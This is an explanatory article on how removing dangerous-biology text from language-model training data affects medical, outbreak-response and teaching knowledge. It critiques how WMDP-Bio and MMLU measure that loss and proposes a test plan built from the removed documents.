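# Measuring What Biology-Filtered Language Models Lose in Medicine, Outbreak Response and Teaching

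## What biology filtering does and how its cost is usually reported

Biology filtering means removing text about dangerous biology from a language model's training data. Most of that text concerns how pathogens spread, how they change and how a laboratory can alter them. Developers hope that a model that never learned the relevant facts cannot help anyone build a biological weapon. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that developers of the largest models increasingly filter their training text in some way. Developers also filter the training data of some gene and protein models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Evo 2, a genome model whose training data leaves out the viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells.

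Hospitals, health departments and schools rely every day on much of the knowledge that filtering is meant to remove. A doctor treating anthrax and a person hoping to spread it both need to know how it gets into the lungs. A developer who filters should therefore report what the model lost as a result. Developers usually report no measurable loss, but how informative that result is depends on what they measured.

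### Where knowledge enters a model and where it can come out

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining. The developer runs a huge body of text, the corpus, through the model and gradually adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) so that it gets better at predicting the next token, a word or part of a word. For the Qwen3 models, the first stage alone used 30 trillion tokens, according to *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025). Nobody reads a corpus of that size, so virology papers are included along with everything else.

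Many developers then add a shorter stage, called annealing or mid-training, before the final training that turns the model into an assistant. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, for example, trained on about 5 trillion tokens of mostly web text, followed by annealing runs of 50 billion tokens each. *ReMiT* (2026) describes two changes at this stage. The text shifts from general web pages to a better mixture with more science, code and worked reasoning, and the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) falls from its plateau to nearly zero.

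Annealing probably matters more for a biology filter than its size suggests, because developers concentrate scientific text there. Academic and encyclopedic text made up about 30% of the tokens in the annealing mix that O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) assembled for *Deep Ignorance*. Filtering only the pretraining corpus would leave that text untouched, and filtering the annealing data too broadly would remove text that the developer had added to make the model good at science.

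In pretraining data filtering, the developer removes chosen documents from the corpus before training the model on the rest. To measure the effect, someone also has to train an unfiltered twin, which is the same model trained on the same kind of corpus with the chosen text left in.

Unlearning starts from the other end, with a finished model that already has the knowledge. The developer picks a forget set, text or questions on which the model should come to fail, and a retain set on which it should stay as it was. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, give a recipe of this kind, under the name CUT in an early version and RMU in the published one. Further training minimises a sum of two terms:

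$$L = L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha \, L_{\text{retain}}$$

Both terms are computed from the model's activations, the numbers it produces internally while processing a text. The first term shrinks as the activations on forget-set text move towards a target that represents not knowing the subject. The second term, weighted by α, is smaller the closer the activations on retain-set text stay to those of the original model. The formula has no term that directly preserves knowledge that appears in neither set.

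Unlearning is much cheaper, and the original model is available for comparison. However, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) notes that current methods fail after a few steps of adversarial fine-tuning, meaning further training by someone who wants the knowledge back. *Beyond Data Filtering* describes a method between filtering and unlearning, in which the developer steers the unwanted knowledge into a small part of the parameters during training and then removes that part.

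### How a filter sorts documents

The simplest filter is a blocklist. A program searches each document for listed terms, such as "reverse genetics" or the names of certain viruses, and removes the document or sets it aside for closer review if enough of them occur. String matching takes very little compute, which matters when there are hundreds of millions of documents to filter. But a match doesn't show what the document is for, and a hospital leaflet on infection control may well share a vocabulary with a paper on making a virus more transmissible.

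A trained classifier is a second, usually small, model that learns to score documents from examples that people or a larger model have labelled as unwanted or harmless. The developer removes documents that score above a chosen threshold. Because the classifier works from the wording of whole passages, it can in principle tell the leaflet from the paper. It also takes more compute to run than a blocklist, so some pipelines, including that of O'Brien and colleagues, can send it only the documents that the blocklist has caught. The classifier can then restore harmless documents, but it cannot catch dangerous ones that the blocklist missed.

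Two numbers describe how well any of this works. Recall is the share of the unwanted documents that the filter removes. Precision is the share of the removed documents that really were unwanted. A harmless document that the filter removes is a false positive. Suppose, as an invented case, that a corpus has 10,000 documents, that 200 of them are on the unwanted topic, and that the developer tries the filter at two settings:

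| | Strict setting | Lenient setting |
|---|---|---|
| Documents removed | 500 | 175 |
| Unwanted documents among them | 180 | 140 |
| False positives | 320 | 35 |
| Unwanted documents missed | 20 | 60 |
| Recall | 180/200 = 90% | 140/200 = 70% |
| Precision | 180/500 = 36% | 140/175 = 80% |

Moving the filter's threshold to raise recall lowers precision, and vice versa. A developer worried about weapons will lean towards recall. The resulting loss looks small in the table, where the strict setting removes 320 of 9,800 harmless documents, about 3%.

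But the 320 false positives are the harmless documents that most resemble the unwanted ones, not a random sample. Suppose the corpus holds 400 harmless documents on treating, tracking and teaching about infections, and 300 of the false positives are among them. The filter has then removed 3% of the harmless text overall, but 75% of the harmless text on infectious disease. A reader who sees only the overall figure would have no reason to worry.

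Filtering can also work on a finer scale. Rathi and Radford drop individual tokens from the training signal and keep the rest of the document, which spares much of the harmless text around an unwanted passage. This method has the same trade-off between precision and recall.

### The two usual tests

Most studies use WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the benchmark that Li and colleagues built, to measure what a model has lost. Its questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%. They cover subjects such as dual-use virology, the history of biological weapons, and reverse genetics, which is the reconstruction of viruses from genetic material. The number of questions varies between versions. The early paper lists 4,157 in all, including 1,520 in biology. The published version has 3,668 in all, and O'Brien and colleagues used a biology set of 1,273.

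WMDP-Bio is deliberately a proxy, because a public test of truly dangerous knowledge would itself be dangerous. The question writers instead aimed at facts that lead up to such knowledge, are closely related to it, or form one component of it. A model with a low score probably lacks what an attacker would need, but a model with a high score may still be unable to give an attacker competent help. Li and colleagues also tried to keep mainly to offensive knowledge, because erasing defensive knowledge such as biosafety protocols could block good uses. But offensive knowledge is hard to separate from knowledge with good uses. For example, one question asks which viral vector carries genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells, which a gene therapist would want to know.

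MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, is the standard test of what a model has kept after filtering. It has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. A handful are biological or medical subjects, including college biology, virology, anatomy, clinical knowledge and professional medicine. Students gathered the questions from free online sources, including practice material for the United States Medical Licensing Examination. In one professional medicine question, a man has abnormal blood results after thyroid surgery, and the test-taker must identify the damaged vessel that explains them.

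MMLU was a sensible way to measure how much a model had learned across many fields. Its makers chose multiple choice because free-form writing is hard to grade and had no standard metric. They did not design the test to detect whether someone had removed a model's knowledge of one small area.

### Turning two scores into one number

Suppose the unfiltered twin answers 60% of some set of four-option questions correctly and the filtered model answers 53%. The loss is seven points, and 53/60 is 0.88, which sounds mild. But a model that knew nothing would still score 25%, so that much of both scores comes free. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, take it off before dividing. The result is chance-adjusted retention:

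$$\text{retention} = \frac{\text{filtered score} - \text{chance}}{\text{unfiltered score} - \text{chance}} = \frac{53 - 25}{60 - 25} = \frac{28}{35} = 0.80$$

The filtered model keeps 80% of its unfiltered twin's above-chance performance. A value of 1 means no loss, and 0 means the filtered model does no better than guessing. For essays and other tasks where a blind guess scores zero, the formula is simply the filtered model's score divided by its twin's.

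Adjusting for chance can greatly change how large a drop appears. In the same post, Chen and colleagues describe a fall on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8% as a 33% reduction, which is correct because 2.9 points is a third of the 8.7 points that the unfiltered model scored above chance. For a model that starts at 80%, the same drop would be a reduction of about 5%. A small drop in percentage points on a medical test therefore means little without the unfiltered model's score.

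Retention is unreliable when the twin scores barely above chance, because the denominator is then so small that one or two lucky answers can change the result substantially. It is also an average across topics. In the invented case, 53% could mean that the filtered model is slightly worse at everything, or that it still scores 60% on four fifths of the topics and is guessing on the remaining fifth, since 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 25 is also 53. In the second case, a retention of 0.80 would mislead someone who works on the topics where the model is guessing.

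### What "no loss" usually refers to

Papers typically report the effect of filtering as a lower score on WMDP alongside an unchanged score on MMLU. Chen and colleagues report no significant drop on MMLU, code or prose, though they also checked MMLU's chemistry and biology questions separately, since an overly broad filter would affect those most. O'Brien and colleagues claim "no observed degradation to unrelated capabilities". The convention is just as common for unlearning, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses WMDP-Bio to measure the knowledge removed and MMLU to measure the knowledge kept.

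These claims are narrower than a claim that filtering did no damage. Claims about "unrelated" capabilities leave out the related ones, where one would expect the damage. "No significant drop" means that any drop could not be distinguished from noise on that test, and the amount of noise depends on the number of questions. An MMLU subject can have as few as 100 test questions, and on 100 questions a score near 60% has a standard error of about five points. These limits do not make the claims false, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text may affect a model in ways that standard benchmarks do not cover.

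### Three kinds of usefulness

"Usefulness in biology" lumps together at least three jobs that people might want such a model to do.

One is helping a clinician with a patient, where mistakes can do harm within hours. A doctor might describe a traveller with fever and a rash and ask what to rule out first, which test to order, and whether to isolate the patient. Answering requires knowledge of how particular infections present, including rare ones, and of which drugs are safe for this patient and at what dose.

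Much of the work of helping a health department with an outbreak is procedure and arithmetic, often done before anyone knows the pathogen. If forty guests fall ill after a wedding, for example, the department has to write a case definition (the rule for who counts as ill) and then compare attack rates (the share of people who fell ill) between those who ate a dish and those who did not. Staff usually have guidance documents open in front of them.

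In teaching, a sixteen-year-old might ask why antibiotics do nothing for flu. The facts are elementary, but a good answer must be pitched at the right level, use an example that does not mislead, and show some sense of the misunderstanding behind the question.

A filtered model could plausibly keep one of these and lose another, partly because they draw on different text. The fact that antibiotics do not work on viruses appears on a vast number of ordinary web pages, many of which will survive almost any filter. The right treatment for an uncommon infection may appear in only a few dozen specialist papers, all full of blocklisted terms. A model trained without those papers would still answer the teenager's question correctly but would get the doctor's wrong.

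The loss a user sees also depends on whether they can supply the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models can still use biology in a document they are given, so an outbreak team that pastes in its protocol may notice little, while a clinician who asks without supplying a document will see the full loss. A model may also be able to reproduce a fact without being able to apply it. Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-3, an early large model, could state the order of arithmetic operations and then get a simple sum wrong. A multiple-choice score could therefore hold steady while the quality of explanations or case reasoning slipped, or the other way round.

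The clearest evidence that filtering can remove one skill and keep a closely related one is from Rathi and Radford, who filtered out medicine and tried to keep biology. Their filtered models fell to about chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss on the biology questions in MMLU. However, they built their classifiers specifically to separate medicine from biology, and their models had at most 1.8 billion parameters. A filter for biothreat text removes different material, and nobody chose that material with clinicians, outbreak teams or teachers in mind, so an evaluator has to test the effects on each group separately.

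## What the filters remove and which skills to test

Evaluators can find what a filtered model has lost more efficiently by starting from the text the filter removed than by writing medical questions at random. If a filter took out most of the papers on treating hepatitis B and none on setting broken bones, most of the questions should be about hepatitis B. The removed text narrows the search a great deal, but it can't prove a loss, because a fact in a removed document may also appear in a hundred documents that stayed.

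Few developers publish enough detail about their filters to show what was removed. When O'Brien and colleagues reviewed the field in 2025, several large developers had mentioned filtering their pretraining data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how, or how much. O'Brien and colleagues describe their own filter in enough detail for a reader to trace how it came to remove medical text.

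### How medical terms got onto the blocklist

The filter began with the forget set that Li and colleagues supply with WMDP-Bio. It holds 24,453 papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, including the papers used to write the test's questions. O'Brien and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B, a large language model, list the technical terms in 15,231 of these papers. They asked for terms that are rare or absent outside scientific writing, including the names of organisms, compounds and diseases. They then ran the list through the model again and kept the terms it labelled as relevant to biological risk even in isolation.

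A final step was meant to drop terms that are common throughout biology. O'Brien and colleagues compared the forget papers with general biology papers from WMDP's retain set and kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in the forget papers, which left 6,178 terms. A term could therefore pass even if up to 60% of its occurrences were in the general biology papers. The published steps also include no check on whether doctors or health departments use a term routinely.

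O'Brien and colleagues print a random sample of 100 terms. Many belong to laboratory virology, as one would expect, but over a dozen are everyday vocabulary in medicine or public health, and others appear in ordinary biology courses:

| Kind of work | Terms in the published sample |
|---|---|
| Treating patients | elvitegravir (an HIV drug); immunosuppressive therapies; herpes simplex virus type 1; ESBL-producing Enterobacterales (bacteria that resist many common antibiotics) |
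| Tracking outbreaks | virological surveillance; moving epidemic method (a way of using past seasons to judge when a flu epidemic has begun); subclinical case; *Aedes albopictus* (a mosquito that spreads dengue) |
| Teaching biology | memory B cells; complement activation; inactivated vaccine; bioinformatics |

The filter acts on documents that contain two or more terms, a threshold that is easy to reach. For example, a weekly flu bulletin reaches it by reporting virological surveillance and mentioning the moving epidemic method. The rule also ignores length, so a 200-page treatment guideline is much more likely to contain two terms than a one-page abstract on the same disease. This probably makes the filter act on clinical text more often, since guidelines and textbooks are long.

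### From blocklist to removal

The blocklist caught 8.42% of the about 410 million documents in the pretraining corpus, or roughly 35 million, and 9.36% of those in the annealing data. The strong filter removed every document the blocklist caught. The weak filter did the same in pretraining, but in annealing it passed them to a classifier, which O'Brien and colleagues made by fine-tuning a small model called ModernBERT-Large.

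The weak filter's threshold was very low, at 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. When a document is too long for the classifier to read at once, the program splits it into chunks and removes the whole document if any chunk scores above the threshold. It would therefore remove an entire textbook chapter because of a single suspicious passage. O'Brien and colleagues also trained a model with an extra-weak filter, which uses the classifier in both stages and sets the threshold at 0.5.

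| Filter | Pretraining documents removed | Annealing documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 8.42% (blocklist alone) | 9.36% (blocklist alone) |
| Weak | 8.42% (blocklist alone) | 4.96% (classifier threshold 0.0105) |
| Extra-weak | 0.94% (classifier threshold 0.5) | 2.02% (classifier threshold 0.5) |

Despite its name, the weak filter removed as much of the pretraining corpus as the strong filter. Its classifier could keep documents that would otherwise have been removed, but only during annealing, the last 50 billion of 550 billion training tokens. The extra-weak model lost about a ninth as many pretraining documents, so it is the better one for measuring what a model loses under a gentler filter.

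An evaluator also has to know what replaced the removed documents. For the weak filter, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the removed annealing documents with others that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared, so that the share of scientific text stayed about the same. This is sensible, but it could keep a model's general biology scores high while the topics in the removed documents are still missing.

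### How many of the removals were mistakes

O'Brien and colleagues tested the blocklist on two labelled sets of documents. On the first, built from the WMDP collections and rewritten versions of their papers, the blocklist had 98.02% recall and 58.28% precision. On the second, which added web pages, it had 98.21% recall and 44.02% precision.

Neither precision figure applies to a real corpus. Based on the sizes O'Brien and colleagues give for their test data, about 43% of the documents in the first set were unwanted, so a filter that removed everything would have had a precision of 43%. The blocklist's 58% is not much higher, and it implies that the blocklist flagged about half of the harmless documents. The drop to 44% on the second set doesn't mean much either, because the blocklist had already caught all the added web pages, so every harmless page among them counted as a false positive.

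Those web pages also help estimate how much harmless text the strong filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues collected about 75,000 of them and had Llama 3.3 70B label each as unwanted or harmless. The counts in their data table add up to 8,538 pages labelled unwanted, or 11%, even though the model was told to label borderline texts as unwanted and to lean the same way on technical text about COVID. If these pages are typical of what the blocklist catches on the web, nearly nine in ten of the documents that the strong filter took out of the pretraining corpus were harmless, or around 30 million.

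That estimate is rough because it depends on one model's labels and on a sample that may not be representative. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure precision on the actual corpus, because labelling enough of it would have been a large job. Many of the harmless pages may also have been no use to a doctor or a teacher. For example, non-technical writing about the economic and social effects of COVID was a common false positive.

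### What the removed documents look like

O'Brien and colleagues print twelve removed documents, two drawn at random from each of six sources in the annealing data. The weak filter removed all twelve, so each had both triggered the blocklist and scored above the classifier's threshold.

Six of the documents concern medicine or medical research. One is an abstract about small RNA molecules in the blood of hepatitis B patients, another reviews whether infections cause Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the gut, and a third reports research in mice on why the body rejects transplanted lungs. The others are a short encyclopedia article on combining antibiotics, a question and answer about modifying amoxicillin to work on resistant bacteria, and another about proteins in prostate cancer. A seventh is a popular article on Ebola and other deadly viruses, paired with a summary, and a teacher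 could use a very similar text. An eighth answers a technical question about sequencing RNA from single cells.

The remaining four have nothing to do with biology. They are a news story about oil prices during the Omicron wave, an article on a basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID, a programmer's question about protecting source code, and a set of sentences to translate into French, one of which mentions drought monitoring. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that translation tasks confused the classifier because they had trained it only on English.

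None of the twelve documents looks very useful to someone building a weapon. But twelve is far too few to estimate proportions, and the sampling gives every source equal weight, even though the vast majority of the removals came from scientific papers and web pages. The hepatitis B abstract is therefore probably more typical of the removed documents than the basketball article. O'Brien and colleagues say the removed papers are commonly about biomedicine, public health and virology, and they accept that "our filters likely have high false-positive rates".

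In another experiment, reported in the conference version of the study, O'Brien and colleagues further trained models on about 150 million tokens from 80,000 of the removed annealing documents with the highest classifier scores. This raised WMDP-Bio scores less than the same amount of text from the forget set did. So even the documents that the classifier scored as most suspicious were a weaker source of the unwanted knowledge than the papers the filter was modelled on.

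O'Brien and colleagues write in a blog post that removing about a tenth of the training data did so little harm on most benchmarks that they came to see underfiltering as a more common concern than overfiltering. That conclusion depends on the benchmarks, which barely test knowledge of hepatitis B or flu surveillance. O'Brien and colleagues also expect better filters to remove far less data, which seems right, since Rathi and Radford's token filtering achieved the same effect with less harm to other abilities.

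### Why clinical papers may have gone

One possible cause is the choice of harmless examples, though this is an inference that O'Brien and colleagues do not test. Their harmless biology papers came from WMDP's retain set, which Li and colleagues built partly by excluding papers that matched keywords from the biosecurity topics in their test. A keyword that excludes papers on engineering a virus may well also exclude papers on treating the disease it causes. The classifier would then have learned from many virus papers labelled as unwanted and few papers on viral illness labelled as harmless.

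The same gap could have distorted the blocklist. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an HIV drug's name occurs in 4 forget papers and 20 general biology papers. Forget papers make up 4/24 of the total, or 17%, so the term fails the 40% rule and stays off the blocklist. If keyword exclusion had already removed 15 of the 20 general papers, the share would be 4/9, or 44%, and the term would go onto the blocklist.

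The removal of the hepatitis B abstract fits this explanation, and so does a pattern that O'Brien and colleagues report. The weak and strong filters mostly agreed on scientific papers and web pages but disagreed far more often on StackExchange, a question-and-answer site with a lot of programming. The classifier seems to have been better at clearing programming questions than medical papers.

There is also evidence against this explanation. The classifier's training data included 53,051 web pages that the blocklist had caught and Llama had labelled harmless, about two fifths of all its harmless examples. Some of those pages presumably discussed illness and treatment, though nobody has reported how many. A shortage of harmless virology examples also doesn't explain why the filter removed documents on lung transplants and prostate cancer.

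The low threshold explains those better. Raising it from 0.0105 to 0.5 cut the share of annealing documents removed from 4.96% to 2.02%, so about three fifths of the documents that the weak filter removed had scored below 0.5, meaning the classifier had rated them closer to harmless than to unwanted. Much of the damage may therefore come from setting the threshold cautiously, regardless of what the classifier had learned.

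Anyone with access to the classifier could separate the two causes by scoring two sets of papers, one on treating viral infections and one on another subject such as cancer treatment, matched for length and number of blocklist terms. If the cause is a shortage of harmless virology examples, the virology papers should score much higher, and the losses would be concentrated in viral disease. If the cause is the low threshold, both sets should lose many papers with scores between 0.0105 and 0.5, and the losses would spread across medicine. Until someone runs this check, a test of these models should include both viral and non-viral conditions.

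### From removed documents to a test plan

The evaluator draws a random sample from a log that records each removed document's source, matched blocklist terms and classifier score. A simple random sample of the whole log reflects the proportions of the removed documents, while a sample with a fixed number from each source, like the twelve documents above, requires weighting afterwards. With 1,000 documents, the estimated share of a category that makes up 5% of the removals has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, which is precise enough for planning.

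Two people then independently label each document by topic and by the task it would support. As a working rule, a document supports a task if someone doing that job could give a better answer after reading it. A paper on drug doses in hepatitis B supports clinical care, a flu bulletin supports outbreak response, and a plain explanation of how vaccines work supports teaching. Some documents will support none of these tasks, and some will be the dangerous material the filter was meant to remove. The labellers should discuss any disagreements. They can put a document that supports two tasks under its main one, as long as they do so consistently.

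The number of removed documents on a topic means little until the evaluator knows how many stayed. They can estimate that by labelling a sample of the kept documents or, for rare topics, by searching the kept corpus and checking a portion of the hits. Suppose a filter removed 400,000 documents and the evaluator labelled 1,000 of them, so that each stands for 400. All the counts below are invented, as is the plan for a test of 500 questions:

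| Topic | Task | Removed, in sample | Removed, estimated | Kept, estimated | Share removed | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treating hepatitis B and HIV | Clinical care | 120 | 48,000 | 32,000 | 60% | 120 |
| Choosing antibiotics | Clinical care | 60 | 24,000 | 96,000 | 20% | 80 |
| Flu surveillance methods | Outbreak response | 15 | 6,000 | 2,000 | 75% | 100 |
| Investigating food poisoning | Outbreak response | 5 | 2,000 | 38,000 | 5% | 40 |
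| Explaining viruses and vaccines | Teaching | 50 | 20,000 | 980,000 | 2% | 60 |
| Treating broken bones | Clinical care | 0 | 0 | 70,000 | 0% | 100 |
| Dangerous biology | None | 150 | 60,000 | not needed | not needed | 0 |
| Everything else | None | 600 | 240,000 | not needed | not needed | 0 |

Flu surveillance ranks first by the share of documents removed, because the filter took three quarters of a small literature. It would rank near the bottom by the number removed, well below explaining viruses and vaccines. But the filter kept 98% of the million documents for that teaching skill.

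Small counts make these estimates uncertain. A count of 15 documents in a sample could easily have been 7 or 23, which would put the share of flu surveillance text removed anywhere from 58% to 82%. That range doesn't change the plan here, but where the uncertainty would matter, the evaluator can label more documents on that topic.

The number of questions on each topic depends on more than the share of text removed. Hepatitis B and HIV get more questions than flu surveillance, even though the filter removed a smaller share of their text, because a wrong drug or dose can hurt a patient directly. Food poisoning and teaching get some questions even though the filter removed little of their text, partly because the labels may be wrong and partly because a claim that a skill survived also needs evidence. The questions on broken bones are control items, which are equally difficult but cover a topic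 the filter did not touch. If the filtered model does worse on those as well, something other than the missing infectious-disease text is probably responsible.

Evaluators should use the removed documents to choose topics, but not to write the questions. An evaluator who writes each question from a removed paper tends to pick details that appear only there, which makes the filtered model look worse than any user would find it. Questions on flu surveillance should instead come from the work of a health department. For example, an evaluator could give the model several seasons of weekly case counts and ask whether this year's epidemic has begun. A filtered model that can still do this has kept the skill even though it wasn't trained on the removed documents.

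Outsiders will often have no log of what a filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the removed text as a precaution. A developer with the same concern could still publish counts by topic and task, which would reveal very little. If no counts are available, an outsider can write a blocklist by the published method, run it over a public web corpus and label what it catches. This will only approximate what the developer's filter removed, but it is a better basis for choosing questions than guesswork.

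## Why general biology benchmarks miss the losses

Developers who want to show that filtering was harmless rarely build a test from the documents they removed. They mostly use MMLU. But a model could lose much of what it knew about treating hepatitis B or tracking flu and still get almost the same MMLU score, because of which questions count, how many there are, and their content.

### Which subjects count

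O'Brien and colleagues split MMLU into two scores. The biology score covers high-school and college biology, as a sample of harmless knowledge that a filtered model should keep. The non-biology score covers 53 other subjects. They left virology and medical genetics out of both scores because they judged that these subjects overlap heavily with WMDP-Bio.

A developer who removes papers on how viruses spread expects virology scores to fall. A fall on questions that resemble WMDP-Bio may only mean that the filter worked, so counting it as damage could penalise the filter for removing what it was meant to remove.

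However, virology also includes knowledge that health workers use every day, including what makes an outbreak a pandemic. If developers leave every subject close to the unwanted material out of their tests, they miss the subjects where accidental damage is most likely. It would be better to report virology as a third score and let readers judge how much of any drop is a loss of useful knowledge.

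The clinical subjects have a different problem, which is that they count as non-biology, alongside law and philosophy. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, list the size of each subject in MMLU's test set of 14,042 questions. They also had experts check 100 questions per subject for errors. The table combines their counts with two calculations, which the next part explains:

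| Subject | Test questions | Where O'Brien and colleagues count it | Margin of error at 45% correct | Fall in overall MMLU if the subject falls 20 points | Faulty questions per 100 checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 166 | Neither score | ±7.6 points | 0.24 points | 57 |
| Medical genetics | 100 | Neither score | ±9.8 | 0.14 | 0 |
| High-school biology | 310 | Biology | ±5.5 | 0.44 | 5 |
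| College biology | 144 | Biology | ±8.1 | 0.21 | 2 |
| Clinical knowledge | 265 | Non-biology | ±6.0 | 0.38 | 1 |
| Professional medicine | 272 | Non-biology | ±5.9 | 0.39 | 1 |
| College medicine | 173 | Non-biology | ±7.4 | 0.25 | 4 |
| Anatomy | 135 | Non-biology | ±8.4 | 0.19 | 1 |

### Too few questions to notice

Virology makes up 1.2% of MMLU's test questions. Suppose a filtered model falls 20 points in virology and stays the same everywhere else. Its overall score then changes by

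$$20 \times \frac{166}{14{,}042} \approx 0.24 \text{ points}$$

A developer who instead weights the 57 subjects equally would see the average score fall by 20/57, or 0.35 points. Rounding in a summary table would probably hide either drop.

It would also be well within the noise. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the 95% margin of error on its score is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

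For a model that answers 45% of questions correctly, the margin of error on the whole of MMLU is ±0.8 points, more than three times the 0.24-point change that the virology loss would cause. Comparing two models on the same questions cancels some of the noise, but the filtered model and its twin would have to both be right or both be wrong on about 98% of the questions for a change that small to stand out. Two separately trained models are unlikely to agree that often.

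Looking at virology alone removes the dilution but makes the noise much worse. With 166 questions, the margin of error is ±7.6 points, so a model whose true accuracy is 45% will usually score between 37% and 53%. A 20-point loss should be visible, but not a 5-point loss. Pooling high-school and college biology, as O'Brien and colleagues do, gives 454 questions and a margin of about ±4.6 points.

A loss in knowledge of infectious disease is diluted twice in the clinical subjects, because they make up a small part of the benchmark and most of medicine has nothing to do with infection. Clinical knowledge, professional medicine and college medicine together have 710 questions, about 5% of the non-biology score. If a tenth of those questions concern infectious disease (an invented share), a 20-point loss on them lowers the average for the three subjects by 2 points and the non-biology score by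 about 0.1 points. A doctor who treats infections would notice the loss well before it was visible in the benchmark score.

### Wrong answers in the virology key

An evaluator who accepts the noise and reports virology separately would be relying on the MMLU subject with the highest error rate. Gema and colleagues estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions are faulty, but they found faults in 57 of the 100 virology questions they checked. Of those 57, 33 had a wrong answer key, 14 had an unclear question, 2 had unclear options, 4 had no correct option and 4 had more than one. One of the errors involves a suggestion to send the American army to West Africa to prevent Ebola outbreaks.

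Many of the questions with wrong answer keys are quite simple. Gema and colleagues suspect that the errors arose when the students copied the questions, mostly from a virology textbook.

A wrong key does more than add noise, because it penalises knowledge. A model that knows the right answer loses the mark, while a model that guesses gets it a quarter of the time. Suppose, as an invented case, that the unfiltered twin knows the answers to 60% of virology questions and the filtered model knows 30%, and that both guess at the rest. Suppose also that neither does better than guessing on questions with other faults:

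| Kind of question | Share of the subject | Unfiltered twin | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 43% | 70.0% | 47.5% |
| Wrong key | 33% | 10.0% | 17.5% |
| Other fault | 24% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| All questions | 100% | 39.4% | 32.2% |

On virology questions with correct answer keys, the filtered model scores 22.5 points below its unfiltered twin. Across all 166 virology questions the gap is only 7.2 points, because the filtered model does better than its twin on questions with wrong keys. The smaller gap is within the margin of error for 166 questions, so a developer could honestly report no significant drop in virology for a model that had lost half its knowledge of the subject.

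Chance-adjusted retention is 0.50 either way, because the faulty questions reduce both models' margins above chance by the same factor. So if errors are spread evenly, they don't bias retention, but they make the estimate much less precise. In this example, an evaluator would need about ten times as many questions to make up for the lost precision. The real effect is probably smaller, because the models Gema and colleagues tested did somewhat better on the faulty questions than the example assumes.

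The audit is somewhat uncertain because three annotators agreed less often on virology, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.67, than on college chemistry (0.92) or formal logic (0.96). *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) supports the audit in another subject. Its later, separate relabelling of high-school mathematics matched Gema and colleagues on all but one of 100 shared questions. But mathematics is much easier to check than virology, so this is weak evidence for the exact figure of 57.

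Automatic checks can't yet replace experts in finding faulty questions. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) tested several warning signs, computed from models' answer probabilities, on 373 questions that Gema and colleagues had labelled. The signs flagged between two and four of the nine faulty questions.

Keeping only the sound questions would leave 43 of the 100 virology questions checked, with a margin of error of about ±15 points. The medical genetics questions, which O'Brien and colleagues also left out, had no faults.

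### Getting the answer without the knowledge

Multiple-choice questions often contain clues to their answers. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, far above the 25% expected from random guessing. The correct option is probably longer because question writers add qualifications until it is strictly true.

O'Brien and colleagues then gave three language models the answer options without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.67%, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%. All three picked the correct option for 405 of the 1,273 questions (31.81%). If they had guessed randomly and independently, all three would be expected to be correct on about 20. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain Llama 3.3's score, because its training data reportedly ends in December 2023, before WMDP was released.

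Some of the 405 questions may still test knowledge. If one option is a true statement about biology and the other three are false, a model that knows the biology can pick the true one without seeing the question. O'Brien and colleagues' results fit this explanation. The model with the weak filter scored 57% on these questions and its unfiltered counterpart scored 73%, whereas a guessing trick that required no knowledge of biology should have worked equally well for both.

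Shortcuts bias retention upwards, unlike errors spread evenly through the answer key. Suppose both models can use a shortcut to answer 30% of the questions on a medical test correctly. On the other 70%, which need knowledge, the twin scores 60% and the filtered model 40%, so retention is 15/35, or 0.43. On the whole test, the scores are 72% and 58%, and retention is 33/47, or 0.70, which reflects only about half of the loss.

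O'Brien and colleagues' figures show this bias on WMDP-Bio, where retention under the weak filter is 0.58 with all the questions and 0.49 without the 405 that can be answered by a shortcut. The shortcut makes the filter look less effective than it is. On a test of medicine or biology, the same bias would make the filter look less harmful than it is, which is a more worrying mistake for a hospital.

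The audit covered WMDP-Bio, not MMLU, so it doesn't show how common shortcuts are in MMLU's biology subjects. An evaluator can run the same check on any multiple-choice test by deleting the questions and asking a few models to choose from the options alone. Memorised test questions would have a similar effect to shortcuts. Gema and colleagues found that some models did at least as well on MMLU's faulty law and formal logic questions as on the sound ones, and they suggest that the models had seen the questions during training.

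O'Brien and colleagues also used a version of WMDP-Bio that hides the options. They compute the probability the model assigns to each option as a continuation of the question, adjust for length, and take the most probable option as the model's answer. The model can't compare the options, so it can't raise its score by picking the longest one. They dropped 197 questions that make no sense without their options, such as those where the answer is "both A and C".

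### Models too weak or too strong to show a loss

A drawback of hiding the options is that it lowers the scores of models that were already weak. The unfiltered model from O'Brien and colleagues scored 52.79% on the full WMDP-Bio but 36.34% with the options hidden, about 11 points above chance. It scored about 45% on MMLU. They had stopped training it once it reached 50% on WMDP-Bio, to save computing power for the filtering experiments.

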